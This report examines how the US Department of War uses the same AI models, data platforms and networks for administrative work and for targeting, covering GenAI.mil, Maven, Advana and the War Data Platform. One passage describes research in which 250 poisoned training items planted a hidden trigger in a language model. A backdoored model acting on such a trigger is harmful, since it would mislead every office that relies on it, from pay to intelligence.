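# When one organization uses the same AI for office work and for targeting

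## One organization, one set of tools, many uses

Armed forces now use general-purpose AI models, which are not trained for a single task and can be used for many. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A Marine can ask one to explain a housing allowance, and an analyst can ask one to summarize the intelligence on a building that aircraft may strike. *Mixed deployment* means that one organization uses the same AI model or platform both for administrative work (finance, pay, personnel, contracting, drafting) and for functions that contribute to killing. The main such function is targeting, which covers finding, identifying and prioritizing the things or people a force intends to attack, and assigning weapons to them.

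The evidence is stronger for the targeting end of that range than for the pay end. Semper Admin Portal's *Pay and entitlements*, a page on an unofficial proof-of-concept site for US Marines, lists AI prompts for determining a housing allowance and resolving a pay discrepancy. The site disclaims any authority over pay decisions, and the page doesn't show how common this use is. For targeting, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on a former technology chief of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting. He described language models that take in thousands of detections from image-recognition software, find patterns in them over time and help analysts work out possible courses of action.

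The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) uses leading commercial models in both classified systems and unclassified office tools, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told reporters that Maven's operators had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Both products had joined GenAI.mil, the department's office-assistant platform, less than two weeks earlier. The two platforms therefore draw on the same product families, but they may not run identical versions. Vincent notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces.

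### What an organization can share

A military can "use the same AI" for payroll and for targeting in at least five ways. An AI service has layers, and an organization can share some of them between the two uses while keeping others separate.

The model, the trained network itself, is at the bottom. Two offices with the same model may still give it different standing instructions, documents to consult or further training. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, calls the Gemini model on GenAI.mil, for instance, the department's "special version". A fault in the trained network reaches every office that uses it, but a mistake in the documents one office attaches is confined to that office.

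A data platform is software that connects an organization's databases so that many applications can use them. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to its installation of Maven by 2024, according to reporting cited by CSIS. Offices that share a data platform can use different models on it, or no language model.

Users work through an interface, such as a chat window or a map, which can stay the same when the model behind it is replaced. Maven's users reach language models through a product from Palantir, which builds the platform. Until 2026 the model was Anthropic's Claude. The platform stayed in place, but by September, Michael said, the department had moved all of its Maven and Palantir work to other vendors' models.

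Offices can also share a network, along with its security approval, and a contract. One contract can cover networks that exchange no data. In May 2026 the War Department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks. Its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" (the department's term for running itself) as purposes of the same effort. Draft documents for a coming Pentagon cloud contract also ask for AI at every level of classification, according to MeriTalk's *DISA rebrands JWCC Next as unified cloud marketplace*. Two offices under such a contract would share a vendor and its terms, and possibly nothing else.

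### Networks and impact levels

The Pentagon keeps classified information on separate networks. Its main unclassified network is NIPRNet, and SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret. The department also uses "impact levels" for cloud services, on which nearly all commercial AI runs. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, defines four of these levels in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). The guide stops at secret and does not cover Level 7, so the description of that level below comes from Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

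| Impact level | Information it may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that needs no special control |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret |
| 7 | Highly restricted data |

Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) defines controlled unclassified information as sensitive government information that is not classified but still requires specific safeguards. Personnel files are a typical example. GenAI.mil operates at Level 5. According to the summary of the rules in Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, Marines may enter 36 categories of personal data into the system, but no health records or classified information.

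The level depends on the kind of information and the harm that would follow if someone stole it, altered it or cut off access to it, so it doesn't show whether a system is used for office work or war. Level 5 already admits unclassified national security systems, a legal category that includes government systems for intelligence, command or weapons. DISA also let an office choose a higher level than its data requires, so routine paperwork can run on a secret network. When the department approves a cloud provider at Level 6, it confirms that the provider meets the rules for hosting secret data, not that a model hosted there can summarize an intelligence report correctly.

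The separation between networks may also become less important. Andrew Mapes, then the department's acting deputy chief for data and AI, told Federal News Network that the department was working to extend GenAI.mil from Level 5 to Levels 6 and 7. The office assistant would then run at the same levels as intelligence and targeting software, and the two would be separated mostly by access permissions.

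### Two meanings of "dual use"

People often call AI a dual-use technology, but the term's older meaning fits mixed deployment badly. In export control, a dual-use good is a civilian product that someone else could turn into a weapon or use to make one, such as a chemical used in both pesticide and nerve gas, or a machine tool that can cut parts for a pump or a centrifuge. The worry is that a buyer will divert the product, so governments check buyers and license sales.

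In a mixed deployment, the same organization uses a tool for both harmless and lethal work, usually lawfully, and may have bought it with both in mind. The tool doesn't cross a border or pass to an unknown buyer when its use changes, so an export license provides no check. Any checks have to work inside the organization or through its contract with the vendor.

### From target lists to email

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wide range of military uses of AI. It starts with decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends decisions that a human formally makes. Some of these systems sort intelligence, while others, such as Lavender, recommend targets. Lavender is an Israeli database that scores individuals on phone records, social media connections and changes of address. The survey also covers weapons that choose their own targets for part or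 all of a mission, and support work such as predicting which aircraft parts will fail, refueling in flight and playing out war games. Its last examples are office tools, including GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that searches the department's policies, and chatbots that answer email and draft reports for what the paper calls the military "as a corporate body".

They argue that a criticism of one of these systems often doesn't apply to another, so debate and regulation should deal with particular systems and drop the word "AI" wherever possible. Their examples are persuasive. A face-recognition system may produce false matches and do worse on some ethnic groups. A program that processes intercepted Russian speech may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. They ask whether a South Korean anti-tank missile has had enough training, since the 800,000 image frames its maker advertises equal,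 by their calculation, less than ten hours of film. In a policy-search tool, a language model may replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning. No single test would catch all of these problems, and a rule broad enough to cover them all would probably be useless for each.

The argument works best for systems built for one job, such as the missile's image recognizer. A general-purpose model's category depends on the request someone has just typed. Language models appear throughout the survey, where they write intelligence briefings, invent events for war games, search policy and answer mail. Wood and colleagues come close to conceding this point. They set aside the context of use for reasons of length, but grant that context usually matters more than the system does in judging whether a use is permissible. In a footnote, they also allow that a language model inside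 another system complicates matters.

Even when a language model is known to be part of a military system, people disagree about what it does there. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on to Maven, a sophisticated interface that helped other components work together but did not itself recommend targets. CSIS relays an official's estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. That estimate comes from one anonymous person, as reported in a book, and deserves caution. The two accounts are compatible, because an interface can change how fast a force strikes without nominating targets. A definition of mixed deployment therefore has to include everything that contributes to killing, not only the software that draws up the target list.

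A second difficulty, which the survey's own evidence shows, is that some faults come from the model rather than the task. Language models sometimes invent facts, and Wood and colleagues treat this as a problem for every office tool built on them. They also cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data were enough to compromise a model, for example by planting a hidden trigger. They stretch that result when they infer that virtually all language models are likely at risk, since it shows that sabotage is possible but not that it is probable. Still, a sabotaged model would have the same trigger in the pay office as in the intelligence cell. Assessing each use separately is right for faults that come from the task, but for faults that come from the model it would mean examining the same flaw many times or leaving each office to assume that another had done so.

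### Why armed forces share tools

The first argument for sharing a model is cost. Michael has described how much work it takes to fit a commercial model into a classified system. Once the department has done that work, a second use of the same model costs far less than the first. Separate tools also duplicate one another. In January 2026 the Marine Corps ordered its people to move overlapping general-purpose AI use onto GenAI.mil, to make better use of resources and give everyone the same experience, according to Semper Admin Portal's summary, *MARADMIN 018/26*. DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force was meanwhile sidelining its own chatbot, NIPRGPT. Marines could still use other models, however, such as one that the Army manages.

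Common data may be the stronger argument for a shared platform. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such platforms his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that work now done in one system used to take eight or nine, with people moving detections between them by hand. Each manual transfer risks copying errors or the use of an old version, so a shared platform can make targeting faster and, depending on how the force uses the time saved, more careful.

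People who learn to use AI on memos also need less training when a similar assistant is introduced in a planning cell. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn.

The Pentagon has already run into a drawback of sharing one model. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, because any vendor can fall behind. The department has responded by keeping common platforms and putting several models on them, which reduces the dependence but multiplies the testing required.

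Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai say that American military AI used to consist of separate projects, such as image recognition and office automation, but that models, cloud services and operational data are now beginning to connect inside classified networks.

### Four questions

Shared tools seldom stay confined to their original use. *Capability spillover* occurs when a tool, its data or its users' skills move from the use for which an organization adopted the tool to another. It can run from office work to targeting or the reverse. Maven, for example, was built for targeting but now has a language-model library of the rules on disclosing intelligence to allies, which is office work. Spillover may be planned or unplanned, and it can occur in one layer without the others, as when staff carry a habit learned on an office chatbot into a secret network that runs a different model. The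 savings that make sharing attractive also drive spillover, because adding another use costs little.

Testing raises the problem of *evaluation scope*, meaning the tasks, data and conditions for which a test result is valid. A question about a housing allowance has a right answer in a published regulation, and a clerk may have an hour to look it up. An intelligence summary may rest on contradictory reports about an enemy who is trying to deceive, and the commander may want it in minutes. A high score on the allowance questions is therefore weak evidence that the AI can write reliable intelligence summaries. Some results may still carry over, but finding out which ones requires experiments.

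Vendors can also restrict use through an *acceptable-use policy*, which states what customers may not do with a product. An all-lawful-uses term instead lets the customer do anything the law permits. The May 2026 agreements provide for "lawful operational use", a standard that was at the center of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The strength of a policy depends on its wording, on whether the vendor can find out what happens on a network it may be unable to access, and on what it can do about a breach short of cutting off the customer.

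Finally, governments sort AI by *risk tier*, a category in a law or policy that sets how much scrutiny a use receives. Tiers work well for a system with one purpose, but a model with many purposes falls into several tiers at once. Regulators can treat the whole model according to its riskiest use, judge each use separately, or exempt military uses altogether. Judging each use separately seems the most sensible, but it requires the organization to know what its people are doing with the tool. That is hard on a platform like GenAI.mil, where, by the War Department's count, more than 1.3 million people entered tens of millions of prompts in the first five months.

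## Advana: an audit database that became a war data platform

An organization can use the same records, as well as the same models, for office work and for war. Advana, short for "advancing analytics", is the Pentagon's biggest platform for analyzing data. The department's accountants built it to help pass a financial audit, and its core has been called the War Data Platform since January 2026.

### From accounts to evacuations

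The Pentagon's comptroller, also its chief financial officer, had to account for money across thousands of business systems, most of which could not exchange data. Auditors need to trace the totals in a financial statement back to individual transactions, so in 2017 the comptroller's staff and the department's finance agency began assembling a "universe of transactions," according to the congressional auditor in MeriTalk's *DoD cutting improper payments legacy IT financial systems still need work*. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2018 then required a shared repository of business data.

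The early system had 250 users and 6.6 billion transactions, and it already ran on the unclassified and secret networks. Those figures come from *Advana Industry Day* (2024), a presentation to contractors by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had taken over the platform by then. Newsroom America reported that the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

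Advana grew to 17,000 users after its unclassified part moved to Amazon's cloud. Officials used it to manage the COVID-19 response, track evacuees from Afghanistan, and follow weapons use in Ukraine alongside American stockpiles. O'Toole's *Advana / Enterprise Platform Capabilities* quotes a May 2021 memo in which the deputy secretary made Advana the single authoritative data platform for the Pentagon's top leadership.

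An armed service could add its own uses by renting a "community space" on Advana, which cost less than a separate system. The Navy's space, Jupiter, had more than 16,000 active users by 2024. CDAO also credits the platform, in its original financial role, with identifying $12.7 billion in improper payments since 2020. The congressional auditor put the improper payments the department avoided at $5.5 billion or more from 2020 to June 2023.

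As Advana grew, it accumulated a large collection of tools that few people outside one office needed. Andrew Mapes of CDAO said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that many of them may not have served the whole department.

### Pay and personnel records

The best evidence that Advana holds pay data is a privacy notice of the kind US agencies must publish when they keep files that staff can look up by a person's name. The Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2020) describes a repository that the comptroller ran, covering all service members as well as civilian employees, contractors and dependents. The records include pay, wage and earnings information, tax withholding, leave, time and attendance, personnel files and medical records. Their sources include systems that feed the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays the force.

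The notice never mentions Advana. The Department of Defense's *Advana* (2023), a chapter of the department's financial regulations, provides the link by identifying Advana as the common enterprise data repository that the 2018 law required. The chapter requires every part of the department to send Advana daily transactions from all business systems, and it lists "People Analytics" among the platform's subjects.

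The two documents show that the department allowed the repository to hold pay records and ordered its offices to supply them. They do not list the payroll files that Advana has loaded, and neither describes the platform as calculating or issuing anyone's pay. The tool for catching improper payments does not establish that Advana holds payroll files, because it grew out of accounts payable, the office that pays suppliers' bills, according to DVIDS's *Advana improper payment tool will save millions*. The collection was still incomplete in May 2026, when deputy chief financial officer Tom Harker said the department needed to bring in data from every financial, personnel and logistics system, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to lean on AI to achieve audit goals* (2026).

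The permitted uses of these records widened quickly. The 2020 notice already covered reports on combat readiness as well as audits. In January 2021 the department extended the repository to all its components. It said new systems would use the same data "for the same purposes", but in the same notice it rewrote those purposes to include predictive models to measure the effectiveness of combat units, as Nextgov's *DOD Expands Data Repository for Business Information Across the Enterprise* (2021) reported. In this case of capability spillover through data, a record created to pay someone could, under the notice, help estimate whether that person's unit was ready to fight.

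### The January 2026 memo

Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg split the Advana program among three teams on January 9, 2026, in the Department of War memo *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability*. He wrote that six years of growth had made the platform too complex to support AI for war, intelligence and administration.

The War Data Platform team took over Advana's core data integration layer, the software that collects records from other systems and converts them to common formats. The team's job is to expand that layer so that AI agents and other applications across the department can use it. A second team, Advana for Financial Management, kept the accounting applications and the audit work. The third, WDP Application Services, got everything else and was ordered to sort through the remaining applications and help their owners move to the new platform.

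Feinberg attached deadlines:

| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| 30 days | CDAO assigns more Advana staff to finance and sets up a separate control plane for it; the comptroller appoints a program manager |
| 60 days | CDAO submits a plan for the expanded data layer and, with the comptroller, reviews every application, moving or dropping those that serve neither the audit nor another critical use |
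| 120 days | CDAO writes formal requirements for the War Data Platform |
| 270 days after the platform and the finance program are fully operational | CDAO recommends whether to make them programs of record, which have a lasting place in the budget |

A control plane is the part of a computing system where administrators decide who gets access, what runs and how much computing power it receives. With its own control plane, the finance team can set its priorities without asking the people who run the war side. Feinberg wanted the comptroller to have "the same independence and control as a Service", meaning a branch such as the Navy. With Jupiter, for example, the Navy keeps its data and analyses separate and governs them itself, but Advana supplies the underlying infrastructure, data operations and basic tools. On that model, the comptroller's office, which founded Advana, now has more control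 than an ordinary user but doesn't run the underlying platform.

The audit deadlines explain the special treatment. Feinberg called for a clean opinion on the Defense Working Capital Fund for fiscal 2027 and on the whole department for fiscal 2028. A clean opinion is an auditor's finding that the accounts are fairly stated. The fund finances internal suppliers and repair shops, which charge military units for their work. Congress has put the 2028 date into law, and Harker warned that lawmakers would take away "significant amounts of money" if the department missed it.

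Feinberg's memo came out alongside the department's new AI strategy. At the same time, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave offices seven days to justify any refusal of a CDAO request for data. The department was making it harder to keep data separate while it was separating the applications.

### What "decoupling" separates

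In a written statement to a House subcommittee in May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, wrote that the change was "decoupling enterprise business functions from frontline mission needs" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The old Advana would keep supporting finance and the audit, while the War Data Platform would be the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence.

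The word fairly describes the applications and management. CDAO announced that it would move GAMECHANGER, the policy-search tool, from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil in June (CDAO, 2026). Harker said the memo gave the comptroller back control of a part of Advana that had been "gone for the last four or five years". A separate finance team may also keep wartime demands from delaying accounting work.

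Administrative and wartime uses overlap in the data layer. Feinberg defined the War Data Platform as an expansion of Advana's core and told the finance team to "leverage" it. The memo also made improving financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data part of the same effort to expand the platform for war. Stanley's statement lists TRAC2ES among the personnel and logistics datasets that the platform shared during the Iran war. TRAC2ES appears to be the patient-movement system that the comptroller's 2020 privacy notice lists as a source.

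In September 2026 the War Data Platform, rather than the finance program alone, received a favorable outside opinion on its financial controls. The department presented this as progress toward the 2028 audit. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* that the new audit strategy depended on the platform.

If the accountants and the war planners kept separate records of missile stocks, the records would soon differ, and someone would have to reconcile them. The comptroller built Advana as a single data layer to escape that problem. But a shared layer also exposes both groups to every weakness in the data that enters it.

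Current and former officials disagree about whether the department can run such a layer well. It awarded Accenture Federal Services a contract worth up to $821 million over five years to integrate the platform, which by August drew on more than 700 data sources. The work includes secure pathways between networks with different classification levels. In DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026), a former senior defense official objected that the department had hired the same kind of consultancy, and many of the same people, responsible for Advana's earlier failures. A Pentagon official replied that the first task order requires measurable results within six months. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS asked why contracts totaling billions of dollars had not already produced an integrated set of data for operations and planning.

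### The inspector general's audit

The department's Office of Inspector General (DoW OIG) examined how data enters Advana from July 2024 to November 2025. Its *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) covers the checks on interfaces, the connections through which other systems send their records. These checks are meant to ensure that the records arrive accurate, complete and on time.

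The auditors started with 437 source systems. They excluded 50 financial systems because accounting firms examine those every year, leaving 387 with other kinds of data, such as logistics and health records. They tested 20 controls from a federal security standard, 16 of them for the platform as a whole. The other four partly depend on the individual source system, so the auditors examined three systems: the Safety-Integrated Risk Information System, the Hypori Halo platform and the Global Decision Support System. They chose these three based on factors such as the number of records and how often people used the data, so the results may not represent the other systems.

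Fifteen controls passed and five failed, but ten of the passes required only that the office have policies and procedures in place. The failures were in managing accounts, making agreements with source systems, checking incoming data, handling errors, and handling and retaining information.

CDAO had no data-sharing agreement with 78 of the 387 systems. Twenty-nine users had special powers to change interface settings or affect how data moved, but the access forms for 26 of them did not properly support those powers. Fourteen contractor forms had expired, one of them in May 2019. CDAO replied that the forms were four years old and that it had since changed the process.

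The findings on data checks matter more for mixed deployment. In its 2024 presentation, CDAO had told contractors that the principles that make people trust audited data applied to everything on the platform. Validation is one of the most basic of those principles, but the inspector general found that CDAO ran validation checks only on data from financial systems and left the rest to owners and users. Users of the three sampled systems had written their own checks, but the auditors could not assume that others had done so. When a transfer failed, Advana produced an error message but did not automatically alert the owner of the source system, and at least one system's owner received no alerts.

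DoW OIG made 12 recommendations, and 10 were unresolved when it published the audit. Management had agreed with several of the 10 but had not proposed steps that satisfied the auditors. It rejected at least four: agreements for the 78 systems, validation checks for all systems, automatic error notices to owners, and a banner warning users that data might be inaccurate or incomplete. It argued that checking data was the job of the source systems' owners and users, while acknowledging that those systems contained inaccurate and incomplete data. It also said it wanted a sharing policy as close as possible to "any authorized user for any authorized purpose".

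Those two positions are hard to reconcile. The owner of a database knows how accurate it has to be for its original purpose, but cannot know what someone in another command will use it for. New users need the warning that management declined to give even more as data is shared more freely.

The auditors tested the controls around the data but did not check whether the source systems' records or Advana's results were correct. They found only a few examples of senior leaders routinely using the non-financial data, although they cited decisions about munitions and the time needed to refill stocks as ones that affect the whole department.

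### One record, two tolerances for error

The inspector general documented no case in which bad data in Advana affected a combat decision. The explanation of how it could is an inference from the different ways accountants and planners use a record.

Suppose a database lists 40 missiles at one depot, but a unit moved them to a different depot two weeks ago. The total number and value of missiles are unchanged, so the error may not affect the financial statement, but a planner who assigns those missiles to a strike will find that they aren't there. Accountants inspect samples of physical assets and would catch some of these errors, but probably too late for the planner. By contrast, a price that is wrong by a few percent hardly matters to someone planning an attack, but the same mistake across thousands of items could keep the department from getting a clean audit opinion.

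The validation checks that the inspector general recommended would catch a garbled file or an impossible value, but not the misplaced missiles. They test whether an entry has the right length, the right format and an acceptable value, and the old depot's name would pass all three tests. Because of how planners use the data, they also need to know when someone last confirmed the location.

The platform's recent success in its financial review has the same limit. The review, a SOC-1 audit, tests whether an organization's controls reliably support its clients' financial statements. DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report* reports that Advana received an adverse result for fiscal 2025, so the favorable opinion in September 2026 was an improvement. But the audit covers financial reporting and does little to show whether a readiness report is current enough to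 rely on when sending a unit into battle.

Errors in personnel data may also last longer once the data leaves the pay office. An underpaid soldier will probably notice and complain, but soldiers aren't regularly shown a readiness model's assumptions about them. For classified parts of the repository, the Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2021) removed people's legal right to see their records and request corrections.

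## GenAI.mil: office assistants for three million military staff

GenAI.mil is a website that gives nearly everyone in the Pentagon, about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, access to commercial AI chatbots for unclassified work. Accountants and war planners, who can draw on the same records through the War Data Platform, can also use the same chatbots. Most of the uses that staff and officials have described are paperwork, but some of the users serve in combat units.

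### Launch, models and rules

On December 9, 2025, staff logged in and saw a pop-up with the line "I want YOU to use AI". People in one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers, a senior official told DefenseScoop (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*), until an email from Hegseth resolved their doubt. He wrote that he expected everyone to log in, learn the tool and "incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (Lopez 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*).

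GenAI.mil opened with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government followed on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had also planned to offer Claude until its dispute with Anthropic.

Adding a model can take months. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former defense official said DISA builds the computing environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

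Early users told DefenseScoop that they wrote award packages, performance reviews, emails, memos and orders with the tool. An infantry corporal used it to draft standing procedures for an entire company. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, Michael gave the examples of job descriptions and annual reports to Congress, which he said now take five hours of staff time instead of 200. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), another official, Jacob Glassman, recalled a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil for such a report and called the result its best in five years. He conceded that there may never be "cold, hard metrics" for the time saved.

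The written rules are short. Users need a military access card and a computer on the unclassified network, and a green banner reminds them what they may enter. Hegseth ordered them to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. In the first weeks, users knew of little guidance beyond a ban on personal data. The Marine Corps has since relaxed that ban for its own members. Lopez mentioned online training, but several users said they had received none. Michael said that by June the policies were clear and 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one in thirty of the users he counted.

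Users also complained about the tool itself. A defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, the chatbot it was replacing. The official's more serious objection was about sources. Earlier military chatbots looked up answers in documents their users had chosen, but Gemini on GenAI.mil appeared to draw by default on stored copies of web pages. The official called this default "catastrophic for accuracy", and a beginner would not know to look for the setting that turned it off. Google pointed to a document on how it selects material but did not answer detailed questions.

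A senior Army official, however, considered Gemini one of the best models the force had received, and a reservist found its training plans usable, though they lacked the military's doctrinal terms. These reactions date from the first ten days, and the product has changed since. The complaint about web pages still shows that the risk of a default setting depends on the task. A stray web page will rarely spoil an award citation, but in an estimate of enemy strength it could introduce a rumor or material the enemy had planted.

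### Counting users and agents

The totals that officials announce in speeches and press releases measure different things. In the table, the February figure comes from the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The September figures come from Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026) and Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

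| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 80,000 | People in the department using generative AI | DefenseScoop |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | People who had ever used GenAI.mil | Department of War |
| April 23 | Over 1.2 million | People who had ever used it | DefenseScoop |
| June 26 | Over 1.6 million | People who had ever used it | CDAO |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | People who had ever used it | Harper |
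| September 22 | About 500,000 | People using it almost every day | Harper |
| Reported September 24 | Over 2 million | Users in a single week | Graham |

The last weekly figure is larger than the total reported two days earlier for everyone who had ever used the platform. The most likely explanation is that the total was out of date, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number in early July. The weekly count may also include some people more than once.

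Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", three times the number of near-daily users that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, gave in September. Michael probably presented a cumulative total as a daily one. He also dated the 80,000 baseline to December 2025, while Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier.

Many users seem to have used the platform little in its first months. In June Hegseth reported 1.3 million users and 77 million prompts, according to AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article sponsored by Google. That averages 59 prompts per user over about half a year, or two to three a week.

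In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets people without coding skills build AI agents. An agent carries out a multi-step task, such as collecting documents and drafting a report from them. Staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). By mid-April they had run those agents 1.1 million times, an average of about 11 runs each. Since a popular agent can be run thousands of times a week, many others must have been barely used. By May the War Department reported "hundreds of thousands" of agents.

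Staff have reasons to use the platform besides liking it. Glassman said the department had lost "really, really good people" through its resignation program just before the war with Iran added to everyone's work. Leaders were "cattle-driving" the workforce onto GenAI.mil.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force in his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The memo sets up seven "pace-setting projects" under three headings.

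| Heading | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite combat units and technology developers test new ways to fight with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Better AI simulations of combat |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
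| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" in place of fixed postures |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for all three million personnel, "at all classification levels" |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | A standard method for building and deploying office agents |

On paper, GenAI.mil is an office project, separate from the agents meant for battle. But Hegseth also ordered CDAO to share each project's infrastructure, data, models and policies with programs across the department "in real-time". If staff on the office project work out how to get a model approved or connect it to a database, the battle-management project can use the result at once. In the memo, Hegseth treats this spread of capabilities between projects as a benefit.

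Its funding rules also give the people who run GenAI.mil a reason to welcome new uses, because usage and "mission impact" are to be the main grounds for giving an AI system more resources or retiring it. Combat exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Hegseth also set a 30-day target for fielding new models, created a board to waive rules that Congress has not written into law, and told contracting officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He said the department must accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend.

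### "The average employee"

Officials describe GenAI.mil more modestly when they discuss its safety. In June Michael said "right now" the department was "not talking about the warfighters in Central Command" but about the average employee. In August OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov they did not want to use the platform's models for combat.

At the launch, however, Hegseth had emphasized warfare, declaring in a video, "The future of American warfare is here, and it's spelled AI" (Breaking Defense, 2025). He later called AI a "lethality multiplier", though he was speaking of AI in general. Michael expected the platform to serve intelligence and warfighting, for example by analyzing satellite data and planning logistics, as well as office work, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*.

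Some of the talk about lethality was salesmanship, and what people have told reporters about their daily use fits the modest description much better. But Michael told the same audience that the department was starting with simple uses, which would "grow to more exquisite use cases" as it gained experience and wrote policies.

OpenAI has also made the practical argument that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. That would rule it out for a patrol with a jammed radio, but not for most targeting, because staff usually choose targets in a headquarters with good connections. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists policy summaries, contract drafts and compliance checklists as typical tasks, but also describes the built-in safeguards as "supporting all lawful uses".

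Speaking about AI in the Iran war rather than GenAI.mil, Michael also said that people still draw up target lists "independent of AI", but that AI can help choose when to strike, based on the weather and the position of friendly forces. That help still contributes to killing, and it resembles the scheduling and summarizing that people learn to do with an office assistant.

### Whether office and classified users have the same models

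For most of GenAI.mil's first nine months, office workers and users of classified networks had different language models. Office workers had Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was one of the few language models approved for classified networks until the dispute with Anthropic, and that it ran there on infrastructure from Palantir and Amazon. The military also had its own language models for classified work, such as SIPRGPT.

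GenAI.mil and the department's classified networks began to share more suppliers in 2026. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose products are all on GenAI.mil, signed the May agreements for classified networks. By September, the department expected to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

Even where both groups use the same product, their versions may differ, partly because the department has separate clouds. Google says it runs military work on its ordinary commercial infrastructure and isolates it with software, rather than using a separate government cloud. According to AFCEA, that let Google put Gemini 3.5 Flash on GenAI.mil the day the model was publicly released. Michael said the department needs a specialized cloud with no connection to outside systems for secret and top secret work. A new model has to be installed there separately, so classified users could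 easily be some versions behind.

A shortage of computing power may widen the gap. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said the department lacked capacity and should match the size of each model to its job. If it follows that advice, people writing travel claims may get a smaller and cheaper model than people analyzing intelligence.

Extending GenAI.mil to classified networks would bring the two groups closer together than anything has so far. The department has intended to do this since the launch, when Michael spoke of starting with three million users and then taking the models to higher classification levels. In September 2026 Mazol still said the department was "going to" do it, on the secret and top secret networks and in special access programs, which restrict information even further, but he gave no date. Officials have not said that they intend the extension for choosing targets.

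### Users who move from paperwork to planning

There is good evidence that spillover through users has reached operational planning, at least in training. DVIDS's *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* describes a cyber defense team that used Gemini in an exercise to organize technical data and speed up its defense plans, with soldiers checking every output. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that students at the college built an agent for a planning wargame after two hours of basic AI instruction, and that one of the builders had used AI only casually. Neither account describes anyone selecting targets.

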